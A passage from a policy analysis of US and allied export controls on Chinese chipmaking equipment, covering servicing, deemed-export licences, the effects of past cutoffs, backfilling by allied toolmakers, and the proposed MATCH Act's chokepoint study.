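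The rule's clearest effect was on American toolmakers' service staff. The South China Morning Post reported that Lam and KLA withdrew American engineers who had been supporting machines at Chinese customers, including the memory-chip maker YMTC. ASML told its American managers in a memo that it was still working out which fabs the rule covered. According to McGuire, all American companies eventually stopped on-site and remote support for advanced Chinese fabs.

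Much less is known about Americans who worked directly for Chinese companies. Those whose jobs supported an advanced fab had to stop that work or get a licence. There is no reliable public count of how many resigned, and such a count would be hard to interpret because people can give up US citizenship or a green card and stay in the same job, or keep their job title and stop doing the restricted work.

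The effect of losing these people on Chinese chipmaking is also hard to isolate, because the same package restricted tools and components. McGuire credits the controls as a whole with keeping China at 7 nm. But he says that SMIC South, China's most advanced fab, has kept operating, added capacity and improved its yields with help from allied companies, despite being cut off from American technology. Losing American engineers evidently didn't stop the fab, though it may have slowed it.

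A comparison within one fab would be more informative. Lam's engineers left in 2022, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's could largely stay. If Lam's etchers then started breaking down more often and Tokyo Electron's did not, the likely reason would be the loss of Lam's support. The analyst would still have to separate the effect of losing engineers from the effect of losing spare parts, perhaps by looking at faults that staff can fix without a new part. Chinese fabs have the breakdown records and won't publish them, but allied service engineers may have seen enough to give officials a rough answer.

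### What servicing passes on

Field engineers install a machine, adjust it and keep it running. Advanced equipment depends on calibration, spare parts and software updates, according to the components distributor IBS Electronics. The most skilled part of the job is diagnosis. For example, if an etcher begins cutting slightly too deep on one side of the wafer, the cause could be the chuck, the gas supply, the generator or a worn ring at the wafer's edge. A field engineer who has seen the same pattern at ten other fabs may know where to look first, while the fab's own staff might spend a week replacing good parts.

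Fab staff who work beside such an engineer can learn to do routine maintenance and recognise common faults. Collins found that laser builders needed this kind of personal contact. But Collins also found that scientists could politely protect their secrets from visitors by answering every question but volunteering nothing. A toolmaker can protect its knowledge by keeping the diagnostic software to itself and sending its own people for difficult repairs.

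Even a fab technician who learned everything a field engineer knows would not know how to design the machine, and someone who can quickly replace a laser may not know how to make one. Fab technicians can therefore probably learn a lot from servicing about how to run foreign tools, but much less about how to build them. Chinese toolmakers benefit more from servicing if they hire these technicians, who know from experience which parts of a foreign machine fail and how its supplier fixes them.

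Allied engineers still play a large part in servicing China's chipmaking equipment. McGuire testified in November 2025 that allied companies had staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei, and that China probably couldn't keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* called for restrictions on ASML's servicing in June 2026, so the work had presumably continued. *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, by the consultancy Capstone, also argues that China's installed machines could degrade without outside servicing, because they need frequent, complex maintenance.

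Critics of allied servicing worry that China depends on it to keep making advanced chips, and that it teaches Chinese staff valuable skills. These worries partly conflict, because the more SMIC has learned from years of working beside ASML's engineers, the better it could probably cope without them. If it still can't maintain its scanners itself, those engineers can't have taught it very much about the hardest repairs.

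Both worries could still be justified if SMIC has the skills but needs ASML's spare parts or software. So officials would need to know what happens on a typical visit. A fab that calls ASML because only ASML can supply a new laser needs a component, while a fab that has a spare laser but nobody who can align it needs know-how.

### How toolmakers learn from fabs

Know-how also comes from the customer. A new etcher may work well in its maker's laboratory and still fail in a fab, partly because a laboratory doesn't run it for long enough to find the rarer faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault occurs once in every 500 hours of operation. A toolmaker runs one machine in its laboratory for 40 hours a week, while a fab runs 20 of them for 160 hours a week. In a year, they would see the fault this many times:

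$$\frac{1 \times 40 \times 52}{500} \approx 4 \qquad\qquad \frac{20 \times 160 \times 52}{500} \approx 333$$

Engineers who see four examples of a fault a year may not realise they are the same fault, but with 333 they can check whether it occurs more often after cleaning, with a certain gas or on machines with a certain valve. The fab can also tell them whether the finished chips worked, which matters because a hole that looks perfect under the toolmaker's microscope may cause a failure several hundred steps later.

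This only helps if the fab shares its data and accepts some spoiled wafers, which Chinese fabs had little reason to do while they could buy proven foreign tools. The polishing toolmaker Hwatsing is an example of how cooperation can help. CSET describes closer coordination between Hwatsing and Chinese fabs, and says the company contributed to China's gains in polishing tools. The same cooperation might achieve less for a machine as complex as a scanner.

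Hwatsing's experience fits CSIS's argument that American controls pushed Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers. But CSET measured the gains in polishing tools from 2019, before the main controls, so the controls may not explain all the growth. Two American toolmakers that stand to lose sales from controls, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the CSIS work.

A fab that is still developing its process may be an especially good partner for a toolmaker, because it can adjust the process to suit the machine. The Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier seems to have found such a partner in Huali, the contract chipmaking business of China's second-largest chipmaker, Hua Hong. According to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, Huali began developing a 7 nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai in 2025 with SiCarrier's support, and planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end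 of 2026.

The story relies on unnamed sources and doesn't specify which of SiCarrier's machines, if any, Huali is using for the most difficult steps. "Support" could mean anything from supplying a few simple tools to designing much of the process. But supplying even simple tools would give SiCarrier experience it couldn't get in a laboratory. The same story, from April 2026, reported that the US government had ordered American toolmakers to stop certain shipments to Fab 6, which gives Huali another reason to work with Chinese suppliers.

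Chinese toolmakers may also be getting help from foreign fabs. The press has reported that Samsung and SK Hynix tested AMEC's etchers, though Samsung denied it. A trial at either company would help AMEC even if no order followed, because both have long experience with the best American and Japanese etchers and could tell AMEC where its machine falls short. Samsung's denial is weak evidence, since it would have reason to deny a real trial if it feared trouble with Washington. A chipmaker may also test another supplier's machine just to get a better price from its usual one. Officials could ask both companies, since South Korea is an American ally.

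What a toolmaker learns from one fab doesn't automatically reach other toolmakers. An essay in American Affairs (2026) divides the Chinese industry into a network led by Huawei and a group of older toolmakers, and the two compete for funding and influence. Collins found that competing British universities hid things from one another, and one of them lost perhaps six months and £2,000 over the electrodes as a result. If Huawei's network behaves the same way, SiCarrier's lessons from Huali may not help AMEC or NAURA for some time.

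### The deemed-export dilemma

The United States also uses deemed export licences to limit what foreign engineers learn at American companies. The licences cover technical data and, as CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* notes, source code, so they control skill only indirectly. An engineer who can't see the drawings for a new light source can't work on it, and won't gain the tacit know-how the work would have taught.

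In 2021, CSET argued for looser rules on the grounds that they would keep foreign engineers at American companies. Hunt and Zwetsloot had made that case more fully six months earlier. They argued that the Chinese government would probably welcome it if far fewer Chinese engineers went to the United States. They also cited research showing that chip companies may respond to limits on foreign staff by moving work abroad, where know-how can be harder to protect. They expected investment screening and better cyber security to protect more technology with less risk of driving people away.

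The idea that restrictions drive people away has some support. MERICS's *Where China stands in the global race for talent* (2024) warns that top researchers of Chinese descent may move to China if they feel Western policies target them. This is a prediction about researchers in general, and it doesn't show that deemed export licences have led toolmaking engineers to return to China.

The best reply to CSET is that many people go home for reasons unrelated to licences. ICAS, a Washington think tank, reports that 41 per cent of Chinese graduate students who planned to return gave family as their main reason, more than gave discrimination or economic prospects. An engineer whose parents in Wuhan need care may leave even if the licence arrives quickly. Easier access would then only mean that the engineer leaves knowing more. Investment screening and cyber security do not stop someone from resigning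 and taking that knowledge home. Hunt and Zwetsloot themselves say that a few returnees could speed up China's progress, so each departure could be serious.

The survey is also limited because it covers students, who have less to lose by leaving than a senior engineer with a house in California, and 59 per cent of them gave another main reason. Both sides are probably right about some engineers, so the important question is how many more people leave when the rules are stricter.

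An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that an American toolmaker employs 100 Chinese engineers and that four return to China each year. A stricter rule keeps each of them from learning 40 per cent of what they would otherwise have learned. The total that goes to China falls only if the number who leave each year stays below:

$$\frac{4}{1-0.4} \approx 6.7$$

If six engineers leave, they take the equivalent of 3.6 engineers' full know-how, slightly less than before, and if eight leave, they take 4.8. In both cases the American company loses more staff, and the engineers who stay are less useful to it. The calculation slightly understates the case for strict rules, because it treats all knowledge as equally valuable. If the rule protects the most sensitive 40 per cent of that knowledge, it could be worth having even if eight people leave.

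The Commerce Department could find out much of this from its own licence records. It could compare engineers whose licences were approved within a few weeks with similar engineers who waited months or were refused, and ask their employers which of them left and where they went. The comparison would be imperfect because officials probably take longer over more sensitive jobs, but it would be better evidence than either side has now.

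Allied governments can't always copy US rules. According to Tom's Hardware, Dutch anti-discrimination law forbids screening policies that target only Chinese nationals. A Dutch rule to protect ASML's know-how would probably have to apply to all staff in the most sensitive jobs, including Dutch engineers, whom Chinese companies might also want to hire.

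## What happened when supplies were cut off

Between 2018 and 2026 the US government cut various Chinese companies off from foreign tools, components and servicing. Each cutoff was a natural experiment, because an analyst can compare what a company could do before with what it did afterward. None of the experiments was clean, because officials often changed several rules on the same day and Chinese companies saw many of the changes coming.

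### The first three controls

In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed start-up preparing to make memory chips, on the Entity List. It was the first Chinese chipmaker to lose access to American tools in this way, and McGuire says it nearly went out of business. But Fujian Jinhua was unusually vulnerable, because it was still setting up its first production line and needed its suppliers' engineers to get the machines running. UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker helping it develop its manufacturing process, also stopped work within days. A fab with a working line and its own process would probably have coped better.

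In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to cancel ASML's licence to send an EUV scanner to SMIC. This is the cleanest of the experiments because ASML was the only supplier, the ban came to cover every buyer in China, and no Chinese company had EUV scanners in storage. McGuire says Chinese fabs were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by late 2025. Later restrictions on American etch and deposition tools may explain part of that change.

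The EUV ban slowed Chinese fabs but did not stop them. SMIC made the most advanced Chinese chip of late 2025, Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, without EUV. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the chip's performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone (cited in Kwang and Lee, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). Part of that lag comes from the chip's design, so it is only a rough guide to how far behind SMIC's manufacturing is.

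SMIC went on the Entity List in December 2020, but on lenient terms. Officials would presume that a license should be denied only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, which excluded any machine that could also make older chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained licensing records covering roughly the next four years from two toolmakers, which had filed 262 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. Officials approved 149, denied 27, and returned or had yet to decide the rest. The committee thinks the approved tools were very likely not advanced ones. Even so, SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2023. The episode is little evidence of how a fab would perform without American tools, because SMIC kept getting many of them.

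### The October 2022 rules

In October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling a set of advanced tools to anyone in China, and from selling any tool to an advanced Chinese fab. It also stopped Americans from servicing those fabs. According to Gregory Allen of CSIS, American companies could generally sell critical parts and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers until the new rules restricted those sales too. Japan and the Netherlands added similar country-wide controls on tools in 2023.

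China's output of advanced chips has stayed small since then. The Select Committee reports a US government estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Another estimate put that year's output of one model at 800,000, but this production depended on stockpiled supplies and was projected to fall to about 300,000 in 2026. American companies expected to deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States alone in 2025. The tool controls only partly explain China's low output, because fast memory is also scarce there.

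The rules also set off a rush of buying. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said their Chinese customers were struggling to absorb all the equipment and spare parts they had bought. Allen concludes that many of the machines had not yet been installed. Fabs can keep expanding for some time after a ban by installing machines they already have.

American toolmakers shipped more of their machines to China from other countries. Allen compared the top three companies' tool sales in China with exports of such machines from the United States. Sales were almost equal to exports in 2016, 1.5 times exports by 2020 and 3.1 times by 2024. People in the industry told CSIS that much of the change began as a legal way to avoid controls that covered only shipments from the United States. KLA's chief executive made a similar point to investors in 2020, saying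 that a new rule would affect the machines KLA built in California, but that it also had factories in Israel and Singapore. The ratio was already rising before the strictest rules, so lower costs in Asia may also have contributed.

### The December 2024 rules and the Hua Hong letters

In December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 companies to the Entity List, including NAURA and several other toolmakers (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). The department also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools, except those from Japan, the Netherlands and other exempt allies. Before that, an American toolmaker's overseas subsidiary could legally sell certain machines to listed fabs even though its parent could not.

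Sales records from Lam Research show why officials kept adding names. In 2023 Lam earned 29 per cent of its China revenue from companies that were already under US restrictions. That share fell to 7 per cent in 2024. But if the count also includes companies that came under restrictions by February 2025, the share rose from 39 to 59 per cent:

$$39\% - 29\% = 10\% \qquad\qquad 59\% - 7\% = 52\%$$

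The share of Lam's China revenue from companies that Washington had not yet restricted, but soon would, rose from about a tenth to about half in one year. The Select Committee suspects these newer companies were buying in place of the restricted ones. Some may have been new fabs buying their first machines, but several had links to Huawei.

McGuire notes that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted fabs in the three months after the December 2024 rules, and takes this as a sign that the wider rules worked. But three months is a short time, and buyers who had stocked up beforehand would have ordered less anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* reports that Applied Materials' finance chief told analysts American restrictions had shut the company out of about 10 per cent of the Chinese market in its 2024 financial year and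 more than double that in 2025. Applied has an interest in stressing its losses, but it is well placed to know which orders it had to refuse.

The most recent cut came in April 2026, when toolmakers received letters ordering them to halt certain shipments of tools and "other materials" to two Hua Hong sites, Fab 6 in Shanghai and another believed to be under construction. Such letters take effect without the public notice that gives buyers time to stock up. Lam, Applied Materials and KLA were probably among the recipients, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. McGuire welcomed the letters but warned that they would have no effect unless they also applied to the companies' overseas subsidiaries.

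It is too early to judge the result, because Hua Hong's Huali business did not plan to have its first 7 nm capacity at Fab 6 until the end of 2026. Hua Hong has continued with its other plans, and in September its listed chipmaking company completed its purchase of 97.5 per cent of Huali, according to Chen (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*. The change of owner should have little effect on a restriction that names factories, but it puts restricted and unrestricted fabs inside one company, which could make it easier to move machines or spare parts between them.

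Hua Hong may also become one of the first customers for a Chinese immersion scanner. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) relays a report that the state-owned company Aishengna would deliver its first machines that year to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

### Who gained the restricted customers

The Select Committee found that the non-American toolmakers ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their combined revenue from the restricted companies between 2022 and 2024, while the three American toolmakers' revenue from those companies fell by 56 per cent. In 2024 ASML sold the restricted companies $2.98 billion worth of goods and services, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, and the three American companies together $786 million.

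McGuire told Congress that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's overall China revenue grew by only 50 per cent in the same period, which would make their sales to restricted buyers look exceptional. This misreads the committee's report. What grew by 50 per cent was the *share* of their China revenue that came from restricted buyers. If sales to those buyers tripled while their share of the total grew by half, the total doubled:

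$$\frac{3}{1.5} = 2$$

The sales more than tripled, and total China revenue more than doubled. ASML and Tokyo Electron were selling far more to almost everyone in China, and a somewhat larger share of those sales went to restricted companies.

The tripling also overstates how much business these companies took from American rivals. ASML accounts for about 70 per cent of the 2024 figure, and its main products are scanners, which no American company makes. Tokyo Electron's sales are better evidence of backfilling, because it competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in etch and deposition. The growth of the restricted list also inflates the increase. The memory-chip maker YMTC was added to the Entity List in December 2022, so its 2024 purchases count as sales to a restricted buyer but most of its 2022 purchases don't.

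Most of the growth in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales must have had causes other than backfilling, such as the rush to buy scanners. American companies' sales to restricted buyers fell from about $1.8 billion to under $0.8 billion, a drop of about $1 billion, while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained at least $2.8 billion. Even if every lost American order went to one of them, that would explain only about a third of their gain. This rough limit is a little too low because American sales might otherwise have grown.

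Partial figures for early 2025 suggest that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted buyers dipped but stayed above the 2022 level. The committee could not tell whether the two companies were reducing these sales or only delaying deliveries.

### The gap in component controls

All these sales figures concern toolmakers selling to fabs. The difference between American and allied rules was even wider for the parts that Chinese toolmakers buy. When McGuire testified in November 2025, the rules for selling to a toolmaker on the Entity List were roughly these:

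| Part sold to a listed Chinese toolmaker | American seller | Japanese or European seller |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose vacuum pump | Needs a licence | Normally free to sell |
| Part designed for a tool without a country-wide control | Needs a licence | Normally free to sell |
| Part designed for a tool under a country-wide control | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

The December 2024 rules left this gap open because they did not cover foreign parts bound for most toolmakers and exempted the main allied suppliers.

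Law explains only part of the difference. Allen and Goldston found that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. But most allies can control at least some chip equipment that the multilateral regimes do not cover, so Allen and Goldston also attribute the difference to limited enforcement capacity and each government's willingness to act.

The gap has narrowed slightly since McGuire testified. A new EU control list took effect on 20 November 2026. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that it adds some atomic layer deposition tools and four types of EUV-related equipment. The EU also gets around Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement by listing items that its own member states have agreed to control, which could make it much quicker to add a component in future. But the list describes goods rather than naming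 buyers, so a German company can presumably still sell NAURA an ordinary vacuum pump. Edwards and VAT are also based outside the EU.

Closing the rest of the gap would take new allied rules or American pressure, and the allies are resisting that pressure. The Dutch foreign minister said in late November 2026 that the government was working to stop the MATCH Act from passing (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The EU's trade commissioner said that European controls were effective and that "there is no leakage" (Global Times, *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*). A European official could say this in good faith even if Chinese toolmakers were buying thousands of European pumps, because selling goods that need no licence doesn't breach the controls. On the public evidence, McGuire's description was still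 broadly right in early December 2026.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

The best-known disagreement about the effect of American controls is between researchers at CSIS. William Reinsch, Jack Whitney and Matthew Schleich argue that unilateral controls made Chinese fabs doubt that they could rely on American suppliers, so the fabs began replacing American tools with ones from China and third countries. Allen replies that China was already trying to replace American tools. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for toolmaking.

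The roadmap shows what the Chinese government was aiming for before the main controls began. It called for half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines to be Chinese by 2020, a Chinese immersion scanner by 2025 and a Chinese EUV scanner by 2030. Chinese suppliers still had under 5 per cent of the lithography market in 2025, and production of an immersion scanner began only in 2026. If the controls sped up Chinese lithography, they did not speed it up enough to meet the old schedule. But the targets may never have been realistic, and China might be even further behind without the controls.

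YMTC's history supports both sides. Allen recounts that in 2019 it began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers working on it full-time. No significant American control applied to YMTC then, so Allen treats the campaign as a response to fear of future controls. YMTC had reason to fear them, since Washington had cut off ZTE and Fujian Jinhua the year before. By 2026 over half the equipment in YMTC's third fab in Wuhan was reportedly Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*. YMTC had an easier task than SMIC, because its kind of memory chip depends more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography.

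Foreign-owned fabs in China offer a better test of Reinsch and colleagues' argument, because national pride does not influence what they buy. The Standard's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) reports that the two South Korean companies began testing AMEC's etchers about two years earlier, when they feared losing permission to bring American tools into their Chinese factories. The United States revoked their standing permission in 2025 and replaced it with a one-year licence. Samsung denies the tests, and neither company has decided to use the machines widely. Price could be another motive, since Chinese tools can cost 20 to 30 per cent less. Still, the sources call the tests a hedge against American rules, which is the mechanism Reinsch and colleagues describe.

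American toolmakers' accounts are less clear evidence of designing out. Lam's sales in China barely changed in its 2025 financial year. They were $6.2 billion, and the committee's figures imply about $6.3 billion the year before. China's share of Lam's revenue fell from 42 to 34 per cent because its sales elsewhere grew. Allen adds that demand for chips doesn't disappear when China can't buy a tool, because a fab in another country buys the tool and makes the chips. This applies to advanced fabs that move elsewhere, but it doesn't help Lam if the fab stays in China and buys from NAURA.

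Stockpiling makes the trend in Chinese toolmakers' market share hard to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their sales grow steadily from 10 to 12 to 14.4 over three years, and that fabs normally import 40 a year. Fearing a ban, the fabs import 55 in the second year and only 25 in the third. The Chinese share of the market would be:

$$\frac{10}{50} = 20\% \qquad \frac{12}{67} \approx 18\% \qquad \frac{14.4}{39.4} \approx 37\%$$

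The share would double in the third year even though Chinese toolmakers grew no faster than before. This probably doesn't explain much of the increase in 2025, when China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record. It could matter more in 2026. Zhang reports that ASML expects China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales that year, down from 29 per cent in 2025.

Subsidies are another possible cause of Chinese toolmakers' growth. China's main state chip fund raised about $52 billion in its first two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, and about $48 billion more in its third. But some of this money was a response to the controls. Allen notes that after the ZTE ban, Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the industry. Subtracting the effect of all subsidies from the toolmakers' growth would therefore also remove part of the effect of the controls.

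The difficulty of making each tool explains Chinese suppliers' progress better than export controls do. Allen's best example is equipment for making solar cells, which the United States never restricted and China now dominates. NAURA is a leading Chinese maker of both solar and chip equipment, and Allen thinks China has done less well in chip equipment mainly because it is far more complex. The solar case shows that China can replace foreign suppliers without controls, but not that controls have no effect. Among chip tools, Chinese suppliers have over 80 per cent of the Chinese market for removing photoresist and around half for etching at older nodes, but little in lithography. American rules restrict advanced tools for etching, deposition and lithography, so controls alone can't explain why China has done much better in etching than in lithography.

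Data on research spending are also inconclusive. Allen collected figures from eight listed Chinese toolmakers and found that their research spending grew rapidly both before and after the controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Allen suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese companies want domestic tools, while those of 2022 and 2023 made it harder for toolmakers to get foreign help. Stockpiling of foreign tools would also explain the slowdown, and Allen acknowledges that the data can't show which explanation is correct.

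Nobody can measure the effect of export controls directly, because we can't observe what China would have done without them. The most persuasive evidence comes from individual buyers such as YMTC, SMIC and perhaps SK Hynix, which changed their behaviour when they lost a supplier or feared losing one. Controls probably sped up the switch to Chinese tools where usable ones already existed. There is much less evidence that they sped up the development of a Chinese lithography scanner. Even if a control helps Chinese toolmakers, it can hold back Chinese fabs for years if the machines those fabs must now use are worse.

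### Components compared with finished tools

The main test of a component cutoff is the American ban that began in 2022 and tightened with the listings of December 2024. Chinese toolmakers' sales did not collapse. Piotech, which was listed, nearly doubled its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 compared with a year earlier. ACM Research, which makes cleaning tools mainly through a Shanghai subsidiary that was also listed, grew by 15 per cent over the year. NAURA earned about four and a half times as much in the first nine months of 2025 as in the whole of 2020.

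These companies could have replaced American parts with Japanese and European ones, drawn on stockpiles or switched to Chinese suppliers. Revenue figures don't show which they did. If they switched to Japanese and European parts, a joint ban by the US and its allies would hurt them. If they drew on stockpiles, the American ban may not have taken full effect yet, and their results for 2026 and 2027 should be weaker. If they found good Chinese parts, a wider ban would achieve little.

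Their profits are a slightly better clue. NAURA's gross margin fell by 2.8 percentage points in the first nine months of 2025, and ACM's fell by 5.7 points over the year. The price-cutting that Charles Shi described is one likely cause, but more expensive substitute parts, or worse ones that need more repairs, would also reduce margins. Officials with access to allied suppliers' order books could find out how much of the fall came from parts.

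McGuire's claim that Chinese toolmakers kept buying allied parts is very plausible, since the sales were legal and CSL, the Chinese generator maker, openly resells Japanese and German pumps. The Select Committee counted backfilling for tools, but no one has published a similar count of the American parts that these sales replaced.

The order in which governments imposed the controls may also have helped Chinese toolmakers. Between 2018 and 2022, restrictions on finished tools gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy domestic machines, while Chinese toolmakers could still get American parts and advice. Japanese and European controls still work in roughly this way, because they restrict advanced tools but not most parts. This is a strong argument for controlling parts and tools together. But the same problem can recur with the components inside those parts. A ban on generators gives CSL more customers,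 and CSL can keep improving its generators as long as it can import the capacitors inside them.

A ban on spare parts affects machines that fabs already own. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for several American licences to send items to its repair subsidiaries in China and to SwaySure and SiEn, two fabs linked to Huawei. When the Select Committee reviewed the applications, officials had approved none of them. ASML can send most goods from the Netherlands without an American licence, so the applications suggest that it needed some items under American control. If those items have no substitute, the United States could stop certain repairs without Dutch agreement. The committee doesn't say what the items were or whether any scanner stopped working for lack of them.

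The EUV ban is the closest thing to a test of cutting off a component with a single supplier. Zeiss makes its EUV optics only for ASML, so keeping the scanners out of China also kept out the optics. Six years later, the team behind China's EUV prototype was still struggling most with the optics, according to Reuters' sources. Piotech, by contrast, could legally turn to Japanese or European suppliers when it lost American ones, and its sales nearly doubled. Optics are also much harder to make than most parts of a deposition tool, so the difference can't be due only to the number of suppliers.

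## Turning the findings into export control priorities

A study can show which components China lacks, but officials still have to decide which ones to restrict, whose help to ask for and how long to wait for it. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would settle some of those decisions by requiring a study of components, setting deadlines for acting on it and pressuring allies to join in.

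### What the MATCH Act would require

Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, offered the most detailed plan for the study in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. It follows an April draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) with the same timetable. The Commerce and State Departments would have to identify all "key chokepoint" equipment, including components, within 90 days of the act becoming law and every year for five years. An item would qualify if no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, made it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to American and allied products.

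The amendment names six kinds of component for officials to assess: electrostatic chucks, deep ultraviolet light sources, certain radio-frequency generators, matching networks, optics and lasers. Officials could leave one off the final list only if they explained why to Congress and certified that the government had no information indicating that the component qualified.

That certificate could be very hard to give. Suppose nine reports show that Chinese companies make good matching networks, and a tenth claims that the networks fail at high power. Officials could reasonably conclude that matching networks are not a chokepoint, but they couldn't honestly certify that no information suggests otherwise. Adding a component to the list requires only a supporting analysis, so the rules favour a long list.

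A longer list would also draw in more allies. The amendment counts any friendly country that makes a listed item as an "allied supplier country", so listing vacuum valves would add Switzerland. These countries would have 240 days from the act becoming law to match American policy by adopting country-wide controls on the listed items and by requiring licences, normally refused, for almost anything sold to advanced Chinese fabs or Chinese toolmakers. If a country did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to its exports. Officials could delay this once, by up to 60 days, if allies were taking "concrete, verifiable steps". They could lift the American controls once the country had adopted its own.

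The United States could apply some of this pressure through components. The amendment suggests restricting how foreign toolmakers use American parts, and Cymer, in California, makes light sources for ASML's scanners. Washington could therefore forbid ASML to put these light sources in scanners bound for China. The light source may be a chokepoint for the Netherlands as well as for China.

The list would mainly affect sales to Chinese buyers other than toolmakers, such as component makers and laboratories. If an ally did not comply, American rules would ban its companies from selling Chinese toolmakers any item that can come under US jurisdiction, including anything with a chip made using American technology. That would normally include a German vacuum pump with an electronic controller, so the Chinese toolmaker NAURA would lose access to the pump even if the study found that pumps were not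 a chokepoint.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April, is faster and stricter in most respects.

| | House amendment | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| First list due | 90 days | 60 days |
| Deadline for allies | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Chinese output needed to take an item off the list | "High volume", with no figure | 75% of demand in countries of concern |
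| Quality needed | Comparable to American and allied products | Comparable to the market leader's product |
| Components named for study | Six kinds | None |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese fabs | Needs a licence | Needs a licence, which officials would refuse |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The Senate bill gives a clearer test of quality. A Chinese tool is comparable if advanced chipmakers outside the countries of concern would be just as happy to use it as the market leader's, given its cost, speed, reliability and precision. The test works well for etchers but is awkward to apply to generators, because chipmakers don't usually choose the generators inside their etchers. The bar is also high, since generators would still count as a chokepoint even if AMEC could build usable etchers with a Chinese generator that Lam would reject.

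The bill also appears to measure Chinese production only as of the day it becomes law. If so, a generator that China mastered in 2028 could stay on the list, and American companies would keep losing sales even though they no longer had a lead to protect.

### The bill's status in December 2026

In July, the Senate's defence managers included the act in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The House passed its own version of the bill that month, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). The House version had nothing comparable to the Senate's curbs on chip exports, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports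 to China*. Three right-leaning groups then urged House leaders to put the chip and toolmaking measures into the final bill (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

In early December the leaders of both chambers agreed to include the MATCH Act in the defence bill, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to release the text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

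The bill's terms are uncertain until negotiators publish the text. Eastland's sources say the negotiators made few changes but softened the rules on servicing, so companies like ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools rather than face an outright ban. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says allies would have eight months to comply, which could mean either the House's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days with the full extension.

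The change on servicing may be smaller than it sounds. The House amendment also requires only a licence, and the clause that imposes this requirement sets no standard for deciding applications. But under a later clause, officials must certify that they judge servicing applications by the same standard as exports, which is a presumption of denial. If the final text keeps that clause, ASML could apply for servicing licences but would rarely get them.

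### What the study would miss

In 2021 CSET recommended studying component chokepoints, the value those components add, and the channels through which know-how reaches China. The House amendment requires only the first. Officials would not have to work out how much worse an etcher performs with a Chinese chuck, how many chucks China has in storage, or how soon a Chinese company could make a better one. The amendment sets a minimum, so they could add these questions, but they would have only 90 days to answer them.

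The amendment deals directly with only one knowledge channel, servicing, which it defines broadly to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and passing on good maintenance practice. But it would not require officials to study hiring, theft, reverse engineering, acquisitions or the work that toolmakers do with fabs. Officials could find that China lacks a good matching network and ban exports of it without asking whether a Chinese supplier had just hired the people who designed it.

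Confidential submissions from companies could fill some of these gaps. An American toolmaker could share its parts lists and test results without showing them to its competitors. But the amendment doesn't oblige companies to submit anything, so they could choose what to send.

### Ranking four candidates

Officials could use incomplete evidence to make a rough ranking of candidates for export controls. The four ranked here are the light source for immersion scanners, the electrostatic chuck, the general-purpose vacuum pump, and ASML's servicing of immersion scanners in China. Most of the chokepoint tests apply to servicing, even though it is not a component.

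A scanner can't print without a light source, and Cymer and Gigaphoton are the only established suppliers. No public evidence shows whether any Chinese company makes one that can run in a fab for months. Aishengna has begun producing immersion scanners, so it must have some supply of light sources.

The evidence on chucks is conflicting. In 2024, Yole found few Chinese chucks good enough for the most advanced processes. NAURA has reportedly made replacement chucks for Lam's etchers, but no public test results show how good they are.

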